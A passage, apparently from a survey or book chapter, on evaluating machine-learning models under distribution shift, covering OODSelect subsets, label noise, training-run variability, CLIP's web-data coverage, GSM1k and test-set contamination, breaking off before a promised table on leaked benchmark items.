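Recent studies of newer models mostly report how far scores drop, because few include enough comparable models to fit a baseline. *OODBench* (2026) tests vision-language models on ordinary pictures and on two shifted sets. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 86.7% on the ordinary pictures, 74.9% on the milder shift and 58.9% on the harder one. Its published precision and recall imply that half the correct answers are yes and half are no, so guessing would score 50%. Google's Gemini scored higher than GPT-4o on the milder shift, at 77.3%, but lower on the harder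 one, at 57.0%.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help consistently. It raised Gemini's score on the harder set from 57.0% to 68.9% but lowered its score on the milder one from 77.3% to 68.6%.

Two other papers study whether another measure predicts shifted performance better than ordinary accuracy does. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures whether a model that answers questions about videos bases each step of its reasoning on the right part of the video. In pairs of models with ordinary accuracy within 1% of each other, the model with better grounding lost 4–7% less under shift. Effective robustness is meant to detect this kind of difference. But the study has only eight models, and its correlation of 0.83 is calculated from 24 data points, one for each model on each of three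 benchmarks, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) uses the geometry of a network's internal features under P to predict the outcome. Over 20 ImageNet models and nine shifted datasets, its predictions were correct 73% of the time, compared with 37% for predictions from ordinary accuracy. This doesn't contradict accuracy on the line, because the researchers trained a new final layer on each shifted dataset before testing. They measured how well a network's features can be reused for new data, whereas Miller and colleagues mostly tested finished predictors on data not used in training.

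## What a single average leaves out

The comparisons described so far reduce each model to a single accuracy under P′, averaged over the test examples and usually taken from one training run. This average can rise while the predictor gets worse on part of the test set. Two runs of the same training program can also have similar accuracy under P but very different accuracy under P′.

### A loss inside a rising average

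In a hypothetical test set, 80% of the examples are ordinary and the other 20% contradict a shortcut, as photographs of cows on sand do.

| Part of the test set | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (80%) | 70% | 90% |
| Contradicts the shortcut (20%) | 50% | 30% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

The stronger model relies more on the shortcut, yet its average is 12 points higher. If contradicting examples make up a share q of the test set, the stronger model's average is higher by 20(1 − q) − 20q = 20 − 40q points, which is positive whenever q is below one half. A series of models between these two could also show accuracy on the line, because the average under P′ would rise with accuracy under P.

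Researchers have often taken such lines as a sign that shortcuts rarely do harm in practice. Early exceptions include *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further by looking for inverse trends inside test sets whose averages follow the usual line.

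### OODSelect

Their method, OODSelect, works in four steps:

1. Train a large and varied set of models on data from P (between 710 and 4,200 per task), and measure each model's accuracy under P.
2. Record whether each model i is right on each test example j from P′, with Z_ij = 1 if it is and 0 if not.
3. Fix a number S of examples to keep, and search for the S examples on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with accuracy under P.
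4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

Trying every subset is impossible, so the search gives each example a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

corr(Φ⁻¹(acc_P), Φ⁻¹(acc_s)) + λ(S − Σ s_j)²

Here acc_s is each model's accuracy on the weighted examples, Φ⁻¹ is the probit, and the second term penalises a selection of the wrong size.

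Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as an inverse trend. The table gives the largest subset they report for each test set. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few very weak models cannot dominate it.

| Test data | Examples | Largest subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
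| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumours (Camelyon17), hospital 5 | 146,722 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumours (Camelyon17), hospital 4 | 129,838 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Animals at a new camera site (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

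Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, which is true for five of these subsets. But for sketches and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so a minority of unusual models probably produces the inverse trend. The result for sketches was already weak, with a standard error of 0.17.

In the animal photographs, the search tended to leave out bobcats in the middle of the picture in daylight and keep those partly hidden or photographed in infrared. That fits a shortcut based on daylight. The chest X-rays are harder to interpret. About 39% of the selected X-rays show no abnormal finding, compared with 38% of the full set, so a change in the mix of labels can't explain the reversal. One category of disease around the lungs rises from 61% in the full set to 68% in the selected X-rays, a real but small difference.

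Salaudeen and colleagues also had language and vision models describe what set the selected images apart. For VLCS, one suggestion was "x-ray or radiographic", although the dataset contains photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The researchers don't yet consider this method reliable.

### Whether the search could find such subsets by chance

With only two models, a tester doesn't need luck to find a subset of this kind. Take 100 examples from the invented test set, and suppose that only the stronger model is right on 16 ordinary examples, only the weaker model is right on 4 contradicting ones, and the two are either both right or both wrong on the other 80. If the tester throws out 13 of the 16, 87 examples are left. The weaker model is right on 66 of them and the stronger on 65.

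Salaudeen and colleagues guard against chance findings mainly by splitting up the models. They used 60% for the search, 20% to choose its settings and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. If a subset showed the inverse trend only because of chance features of the models used in the search, the trend should disappear in new models.

New models can still be closely related to the old ones, such as two ResNets of different depth. In a further check, each architecture family appeared in either the search or the final test, but not both. The inverse trend weakened but did not disappear, at least on the chest X-rays, the paper's example.

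Other checks compared the selected examples with alternative subsets of the same size. Large random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. Subsets of the images least similar to the training data, as measured by CLIP's internal features, did not show inverse trends either. The selected subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, although each came from a separate search.

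These checks make chance an unlikely explanation for most of the table, but they don't show how many examples a shortcut affects. In the invented case, the subset covers 87% of the test set, but only 20% contradicts the shortcut, and the stronger model does worse on only 4 examples. A search for the largest subset will fill it with examples on which all the models do about equally well. The 77% for chest X-rays therefore doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss, which could be a fraction of a point.

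The cause of the inverse trend is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. If some test labels in a two-class task are wrong, a model that correctly identifies 70% of the mislabeled images is marked correct on only the other 30%, and a model that identifies 90% is marked correct on only 10%. Wrong labels can therefore produce a perfect inverse trend even when no model uses a shortcut.

Salaudeen and colleagues try to rule this out by showing that the most frequently misclassified examples have a correlation near zero. But almost every model gets the hardest of these wrong, and if all the scores are close to zero, they vary too little to show much correlation. They would also not include mislabelled images on which weak models are often wrongly marked correct. Having doctors relabel a sample of the selected X-rays would be a better test.

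Researchers also disagree about what counts as spurious. On one view, which Salaudeen and colleagues discuss, a correlation is not spurious if it still helps on average under P′. They reply that correlations reflecting historical bias, such as the one between occupation and gender, can persist in both training and test data. A model that uses such a correlation will do well on average but badly for the people who don't fit it. Both sides can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether average performance or performance on the affected group should determine what counts as spurious.

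### Wrong labels in the training data

A year before OODSelect, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data can reverse the trend for a whole test set. One of their experiments used Colored MNIST, with digits below five in one class and the rest in the other. They mislabelled some of the training digits and trained networks to fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The test digits had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and class. Accuracy under P and P′ rose together when few training labels were wrong, but one rose as the other fell when many were.

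They repeated this with more than 400 networks on satellite images, after making the labels correlate with geographic region and adding label noise with a probability of 0.5. Networks that fitted all the noisy labels showed an inverse trend. Without the noise, the trend was positive. It was also positive, though weaker, for networks that trained on the noisy labels but did not fit them all, for example because training stopped early. The spurious correlation alone therefore did not reverse the trend.

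No useful feature can account for a wrong label, so to fit one, a network has to use irrelevant details of the mislabeled example, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. Each detail has little effect under P, but a shift can change many of them at once.

They prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose that a classifier uses k nuisance features with weights between τ and M, that the shift moves these features against the classifier by at least γ on (weighted) average, and that each movement has random variation of size σ. If C is the largest margin by which the classifier puts an example in the positive class, then an example it puts there will change class with probability at least

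1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.2, σ = 1 and C = 1, the bound is 39% for 100 nuisance features and 89% for 200. In the simulations, more training data raised accuracy under P with or without label noise. With noise, however, it lowered accuracy under P′, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to fit.

The theorem assumes a shift that tends to push against the classifier. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a slight misalignment is enough and that an exactly neutral shift is unlikely. Both inverse trends also appeared under heavy label noise. ImageNet has some wrong labels too, yet accuracy on ImageNetV2 follows accuracy on ImageNet almost perfectly.

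### When a test set can reveal a shortcut

A test set that shows accuracy on the line may be the wrong test for shortcuts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument about the standard collections. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

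An invented example illustrates such a condition. Each photograph has two measurements, one of the animal's shape and one of the background. Under P, each measurement equals the label (+1 or −1) plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. Under P′, only the background measurement changes, to m times the label plus the same noise. A predictor that uses only shape is right with probability Φ(1) under both distributions. A predictor that adds the two measurements is right with probability Φ(√2) under P and Φ((1 + m)/√2) under P′.

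| Background under P′ | Shape and background | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same as under P (m = 1) | 92% | 84% |
| Half as informative (m = 0.5) | 86% | 84% |
| Uninformative (m = 0) | 76% | 84% |
| Reversed (m = −1) | 50% | 84% |

The predictor that uses the background scores lower than the other only if (1 + m)/√2 is below 1, so m must be below about 0.41. On a test set where the background is half as informative (m = 0.5), this predictor loses 6 points but still scores higher than the other. A developer who chose between the two by their scores on this test would therefore pick the one that relies on the background, even though the test contains a shift in the shortcut.

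Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading test collections and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They consider these collections misspecified for measuring robustness to shortcuts. ImageNetV2 would fail their criterion, while a test like Colored MNIST, with its reversed colours, can pass. For new benchmarks, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. A pandemic can abruptly change which patients a hospital X-rays and why, so long-standing associations may no longer hold.

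"Misspecified" applies only to that purpose. A company that wants to know how its classifier will do on next year's satellite images needs a realistic P′, and if shortcuts still help there, the higher score is the correct one for the company to use. The absence of a line doesn't prove that a test set measures shortcuts. Sanyal and colleagues found that label noise in training can remove the line, and Miller and colleagues suspected that too many near-copies of the same image had done so in Camelyon17's test set.

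The earlier paper led by Salaudeen finds that the popular collections lack harmful shifts in shortcuts, while the later one finds such shifts inside them. These findings can both be true if the first is about the average over P′ and the second is about parts of it. If so, a tester could make some misspecified collections useful by selecting examples from them, which is what OODSelect is for.

### Shortcut benchmarks that disagree

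Some benchmarks already report accuracy on the worst group instead of the average. Waterbirds, for example, groups images by type of bird and type of background. Reporting the worst group keeps a rising average from hiding low accuracy on that group, but results on one benchmark may still not hold on another.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, looked at published results for 22 training methods, most of them meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Worst-group accuracies on two image benchmarks, Waterbirds and NICO++, were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Scores had a similar spread on both benchmarks (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points), so the disagreement wasn't caused by all the methods scoring near the maximum on one of them.

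They propose that a useful shortcut benchmark should pass three tests. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others. Different methods should get different scores. And the benchmark should agree most with others in which the shortcut causes a similar amount of difficulty, which they measure with

K = log [ P(worst group's labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's labels | ordinary model) ]

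The reweighted model gives small groups more weight in training, which makes it less likely to rely on the shortcut. A large K means reducing that reliance helps a lot. K was 2.39 for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting made things worse. Shortcuts may therefore not be the main difficulty in NICO++, which would explain why the methods rank so differently on it.

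ImageNetBG, a benchmark of image backgrounds, failed all three tests. The standard deviation of its group accuracies under ordinary training was only 0.65 points, so no group did much worse than the others. MultiNLI, a language benchmark, passed the first two tests, but its results did not agree more with those of similar benchmarks than with those of dissimilar ones. Bell and colleagues note that its makers never intended it as a test of shortcuts.

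They advise someone with a new dataset to calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best there. They tested this on eight datasets against choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Matching on K raised worst-group accuracy on six of the eight, but the average gain was only about 0.3 points because it lost 3.6 points on one. Choosing the method with the best average over only the valid benchmarks gained about 0.8 points on the same eight datasets, so discarding invalid benchmarks has better support than matching on K. Unlike OODSelect, calculating K also requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

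### One training run out of many

A tester who reports results for every subgroup may still have tested only one of the predictors the training program could have produced. D'Amour and colleagues studied how much this matters by rerunning the same training programs and changing only arbitrary choices, usually the random seed. The seed determines the network's starting values and the order of the training images.

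They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also took a larger network, BiT, that had already been trained on 300 million Google images, and made 30 copies by training it further on ImageNet with different seeds and starting values for that last stage. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies, both in percent. The corruptions are from ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

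| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the spread between copies of ResNet-50 is more than 20 times as large as on ordinary ones. Two copies would typically differ by about √2 × 2.4 ≈ 3.4 points. If a researcher trained one network with a new method and one without it, a 3-point gain on pixelated images would not be good evidence that the method had any effect.

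Choosing the copy with the best ImageNet score doesn't help much. For the corruptions, every 95% interval for the correlation between a copy's ImageNet accuracy and its accuracy under corruption included zero. This is consistent with "accuracy on the line", which concerns models whose ordinary accuracies differ by tens of points. Among copies that differ by a tenth of a point, even a perfect line with a slope of 1 would predict differences of only a tenth of a point under shift.

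The effect also occurs outside neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large British medical database, to build 1,000 polygenic scores for pressure inside the eye. A polygenic score is a linear formula that predicts a trait from a person's genetic variants. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so researchers usually sort them into clusters and use one variant from each. The 1,000 scores differed only in which variants represented the clusters.

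All the scores did about equally well on British participants, but their performance on other people varied far more. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was 0.135 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.20). The usual rule for picking variants did slightly better than random picks on the British participants and no better on the others. A likely reason is that a variant can predict eye pressure in one population because it is often inherited with a variant that affects eye pressure, and the two may be inherited together less often elsewhere.

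A theoretical result in the same paper gives some idea of why equally good predictors fail under different shifts. D'Amour and colleagues analysed simple networks that differ only in their random first-layer weights and have the same error under P. For any one network, they could construct a small shift that roughly tripled its error and hardly affected the others. The shift was adversarial, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary change of camera would have this effect.

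### Separating real differences from sampling noise

Even equally good copies of a network would get slightly different scores on any finite test set, and the scores vary more on a small set. A larger spread under shift is therefore not by itself evidence that the copies differ in quality.

When two copies are tested on the same n images, only the images that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If these make up a share d of the test set, chance alone produces differences with a standard deviation of about √(d/n). On ImageNet, pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 16% of the 50,000 images, so d is at most 0.16 and the standard deviation from chance is at most 0.18 points. The observed standard deviation is about √2 × 0.11 ≈ 0.16 points, which chance could fully explain. On pixelated images, d is at most 0.4 for two copies that are each right about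 20% of the time, so the standard deviation from chance is at most 0.28 points. The observed standard deviation is 3.4 points, about 12 times that limit.

The ObjectNet result is too close to settle this way, so D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test. They kept the images and the total number of errors fixed, distributed the errors at random among the copies, and counted how often the spread was at least as large as the observed one. For ResNet-50, the p-value was 0.002 on ObjectNet and 0.203 on ImageNet. Some copies are better than others on ObjectNet, though a standard deviation of 0.2 points has little practical importance.

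Individual answers vary much more between copies of a network than the averages do. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images of the same classes. Some of this comes from low accuracy, since two networks that are both wrong can easily give different wrong answers. But copies of BiT, which is right on about half of the ObjectNet images, still disagreed on 25% of them, compared with 9% of ImageNet images of the same classes.

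Sample size was a bigger problem in the medical tests. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of retinal camera missing from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera, but that test used only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set. The researchers used the jackknife to estimate the uncertainty in the standard deviation of the scores on each set, then compared the two standard deviations. If the scores varied equally on both sets, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time (z = 2.47, p = 0.007), so the smaller sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

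They also tested ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, this time dividing an ordinary test set by skin type. To account for differences in group size, they shuffled the skin types among the photographs and recalculated the spread within each group.

| Skin type | Photographs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

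Only type IV shows a spread that chance would rarely produce. But with four groups, the probability of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower is about 11% even if all the copies are equally good on each group. D'Amour and colleagues rightly call this result exploratory.

### What to report beside the average

The most direct way to see what a rising average hides is to report a score for each subgroup, along with its number of examples. It is best to choose the groups before seeing the results, because some will score low by chance. If a tester divides a test set into 20 groups of 100 examples and the true accuracy is 80% in all of them, the worst group will still score about 72% on average. If the tester finds a group by searching, either with OODSelect or by sorting the scores, its accuracy needs to be measured again on new examples. Salaudeen and colleagues have published their subsets,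 so developers using those test collections can score a new model on the subsets without repeating the computationally demanding search.

Any claim that one training method is more robust than another should include the spread over training runs. Five runs give only a rough estimate of that spread, because the estimated standard deviation is uncertain by about a third. With ten runs, the uncertainty falls to about a quarter. The average over runs describes the training method, but a hospital will use only one of the resulting predictors, so that predictor needs its own test under P′.

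Many predictors also output a probability, and accuracy does not measure whether that probability is right. A predictor is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of disease, about 30% have it. D'Amour and colleagues compared two copies of the eye-disease network that differed only in their random seed. The two copies had nearly the same calibration as each other on each of the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that uses the new camera and refers everyone above 30% could send quite different numbers of patients to a specialist depending on which copy it uses. A tester can check calibration with the same labelled images used to measure accuracy, but has to check each camera separately, because calibration can be good over all the images combined and still be bad for the newest camera.

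Matched examples that differ in only one detail can show what information a predictor uses. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT from scratch and fine-tuned each of them 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. If gender doesn't affect the predictions, the two similarities should be equal on average. For each of the 100 predictors, they calculated the correlation between the difference in similarity and the actual share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while the correlation with human judgements on the ordinary test stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

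## When the training data cover much of the web

D'Amour and colleagues could call a type of retinal camera new because they knew which cameras had supplied their training images. When a model is trained on a large part of the web, outsiders rarely know what the data contain, and even the developers may not know everything in them. This is a problem for shifted evaluation because whether P′ is shifted depends on P. A collection of pencil sketches is a severe shift for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but it may be closer to an ordinary held-out test for a network trained on the web, which is full of sketches.

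### Copies and familiar kinds of data

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways training data can spoil such a test. Sample contamination means the training data contain copies or near-copies of particular test items. Domain contamination means they contain the kind of data the test was supposed to hold out, even if no item is the same. If the test includes a sketch of a goldfish, a copy of that sketch in the training data is sample contamination, and a thousand sketches of teapots are domain contamination.

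Developers can look for copies by comparing each training item with each test item. If the test set includes a sketched goldfish, that search will miss pencil drawings of teapots in the training data, because none of them looks much like the goldfish. Yet a network may learn from the teapots how pencil lines represent edges and surfaces, which is much of what it needs to recognise the goldfish. Three studies of CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned web images, show how much this matters.

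### The source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP loses about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, half the usual drop. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five possible causes of the smaller drop: the number of training images, the source of those images, the training captions, the wording of the test prompts, and the contrastive loss, which trains the network to match each picture with its own caption.

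To isolate the effect of captions, researchers traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs back to Flickr and recovered their original titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained one network on the pictures and this text, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same pictures and their ImageNet labels. Both networks' accuracy on shifted data was roughly what their accuracy on ordinary test data would predict, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

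They also tried the reverse. They started with YFCC, which does make CLIP models more robust, and removed nearly all the language. They trained a network on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions.

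The remaining possible explanations for CLIP's robustness also failed. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing does. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures added little or no robustness. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of training images as the explanation. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's advantage.

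This does not show which property of the training distribution helps. Varied photographs might teach a network features that also work on sketches, or the web data might already include sketches.

### Removing the closest matches

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP generalizes well because its training data contain close matches to the test images. They used LAION-400M, a dataset on which other researchers had trained an open version of CLIP. It contained near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches with no close match in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

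That correlation could arise because common, easily recognised sketches are also the ones people copy. So the researchers deleted the close matches and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity s between two pictures by comparing CLIP's internal features for them, and kept a LAION image x only if, for every test image t,

s(t, x) ≤ max s(t, z), taken over all ImageNet training images z

LAION can be filtered so that its images are no closer to any test image than ImageNet's are. For ImageNet-Sketch, this filtering removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and lowered the trained model's accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary test images would score only about 14%. For ImageNet-R, filtering lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. On four other tests, including ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, it changed accuracy by less than 1%.

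Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's robustness to sketches. But the rule deletes a training picture only if it is closer to some test image than every ImageNet photograph is. A sketch of a cat can stay in the training data if it is less similar to a test sketch of a dog than an ImageNet photograph of a dog is. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that sketches of other animals and objects remained, and that removing them all would require a classifier that could recognise the whole domain.

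### Removing drawings and paintings altogether

To build that classifier, the researchers in the 2024 study first labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 images from standard test sets by hand. They called a picture natural if it kept the fine texture of a photograph, and a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most drawings and paintings. They classed collages, pictures of text and other doubtful cases as ambiguous.

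They trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the LAION labels and chose one to find natural images and another to find renditions. Since a few missed drawings could spoil the experiment, they set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the images it accepted on a validation set were correct. As a result, the classifier for natural images accepted only 41% of the natural images in the validation set.

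With the strict thresholds, at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION collection, or about 16 million pictures, were renditions. With ordinary thresholds, the estimate was 13.9%. The corresponding figures for ImageNet were 0.4% and 1.2%. The 2023 study's most heavily pruned dataset still contained at least 6.4% renditions, so deleting close matches had removed only a small part of the domain.

The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million natural images and on other training sets of the same size. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, such as photographs in ImageNet-R. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

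| Training images (57 million in each set) | Tests with natural images | Tests with renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP was less than half as accurate on them. The second row is the best control. The strict filter used to make the set of natural images also removed most of the ambiguous pictures and many good photographs, so the set differs from ordinary web data in several ways. But replacing 13 million of its images with renditions was enough to restore the missing accuracy, and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. The table also compares accuracy directly, which avoids the problem of comparing effective robustness between models with different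 training data.

The 17.8% may still be too high as an estimate of what a model can learn from photographs alone. If 2% of the 57 million images were wrongly accepted, about 1.1 million were ambiguous pictures or renditions. The classifier's precision on a separate test set was 95%, which would mean nearly 3 million images were wrongly accepted.

The loss was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to persist in larger ones. This is an extrapolation, because OpenAI's CLIP was trained on seven times as many images as their largest set. Their result also concerns only one domain. On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, the models trained on natural images were as robust as those trained on ordinary LAION data. Web photographs may also cover the odd angles and cluttered rooms of ObjectNet, but that domain would be much harder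 to define well enough to remove.

### Coverage or generalization

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web-scale data creates an illusion of generalization. CLIP did well on drawings mostly because it had learned from drawings, and when they removed drawings from the training data, its performance fell to about the level of ImageNet-trained models. On this view, ImageNet-R no longer tests CLIP on data that differ from its training data, and a high score on it is weak evidence of how CLIP would handle a kind of image that the web lacks.

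Fang and colleagues take a more practical view and recommend designing datasets to make models more robust. A museum that wants to sort its drawings needs a classifier that works on them, whether it generalized from photographs or learned from other drawings. Accuracy on ImageNet-R is still an estimate of accuracy on drawings like those in the test, whatever the training data were. Adding drawings to the training data more than doubled accuracy on them with almost no loss of accuracy on photographs, a far larger gain than most special training methods have achieved on natural shifts.

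The two positions conflict only if somebody uses the score to predict performance on a third distribution. For the museum, coverage is a good solution. A hospital with a new type of scanner can't rely on it, because the web probably has few images from that scanner. The hospital's best available evidence is a test on data that the developers deliberately kept out of training, as in the experiment with natural images.

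Generalization can also reduce the coverage a model needs. In a further experiment, models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Training on photographs evidently helps models recognize drawings, though much less per image than training on drawings does.

### Arguing for a shift without the training data

LAION is public, so researchers could search it and retrain models on parts of it. They can do neither with the training data of most leading models. *OODBench*, which tests vision-language models on ordinary and shifted pictures, tries to show statistically that its items differ from the models' training data.

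Each item asks whether a picture contains a certain object. To find shifted items, the researchers scored objects with two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, and looked for ones that are in the picture but received a low score, or a lower score than some other object. These are often minor details of the scene or objects in an unusual form. An item goes into the harder set if both models scored its object this way, and into the milder set if only one did.

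The researchers then identified 50 open models with published lists of training data that include COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They selected objects from COCO's training images by the same rule and searched all the text paired with those images in each model's training data. If no caption, question or answer mentioned the object, they counted that image-object pair as unseen. For 49 of the 50 models, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of pairs that did appear in the text was at most 5%. From this they infer that at least 89% of comparable open models would meet the same limit. With a limit of 2%, only 27 models qualify and the inferred share drops to 39%.

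The benchmark uses COCO's validation images, so another test used the maximum mean discrepancy to check that the items selected from the two sets of images have nearly the same distribution. The difference was no larger than chance would produce between random halves of the training items.

The 89% figure is less certain than it looks, because the calculation treats the 50 models as independent draws even though 19 of them belong to the InternVL series. "Unseen" also has a narrow meaning here. The models had trained on the same pictures, and probably on thousands of others whose captions name the same objects, so a parked car that no caption mentions is not new to them in the way that images from a new scanner would be.

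The argument about closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini relies on their scores. Both did worse on the selected items than on ordinary ones, by more than chance would explain, and the drops were about as large as those of two open models. But their scores would also drop if the selected items were harder, which is likely, because the researchers selected items on which other models had done poorly. ImageNet-A has the same problem.

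To answer this objection, the researchers used an object detector to collect another set of hard examples. Gemini lost 6 points on the detector's examples and 25 on the benchmark's harder COCO items, while Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, lost 32 and 18 respectively. The two sets are therefore hard in different ways, but this doesn't show that either is hard because it is unfamiliar. For a closed model, the drop in score can't be used both to show that a shift exists and to measure its effect.

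### New questions in an old format

Questions written after a model's training cutoff, the date its developers stopped collecting training data, give firmer evidence because they can't be in those data. To test later models as well, a tester can write new questions and keep them private.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) introduced GSM1k, a test designed to resemble the school word problems of GSM8K. People wrote its 1,205 problems from scratch without help from a language model, whereas GSM-Symbolic altered existing problems. The writers saw three GSM8K problems of a given difficulty and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a further review. The researchers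 discarded another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

They checked the match in three ways. Workers who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two early language models, trained on data from before GSM8K existed, did about equally well on both sets. Those models can't have memorised either set, but they were probably too weak at arithmetic to reveal a small difference.

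Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. With 1,205 problems and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% interval is about ±2.6 points, so the largest drops are well beyond sampling error. Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions (rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests partial memorisation.

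The most capable models of the time showed little or no drop. Either their developers had filtered the training data better, or the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A model can also memorise some problems and still be able to solve new ones. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

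### Leaked test sets in 2026

More recent tests have found stronger signs of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) uses "benchleaking" for test items entering the training data and "benchmaxxing" for training on similar material without the items themselves. Benchmaxxing is a deliberate form of domain contamination.

Researchers gave 20 public tests to four public base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Each prompt contained some solved examples and a question, and the model could keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, that were not in the prompt. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched the test. The table shows the share of items that leaked.

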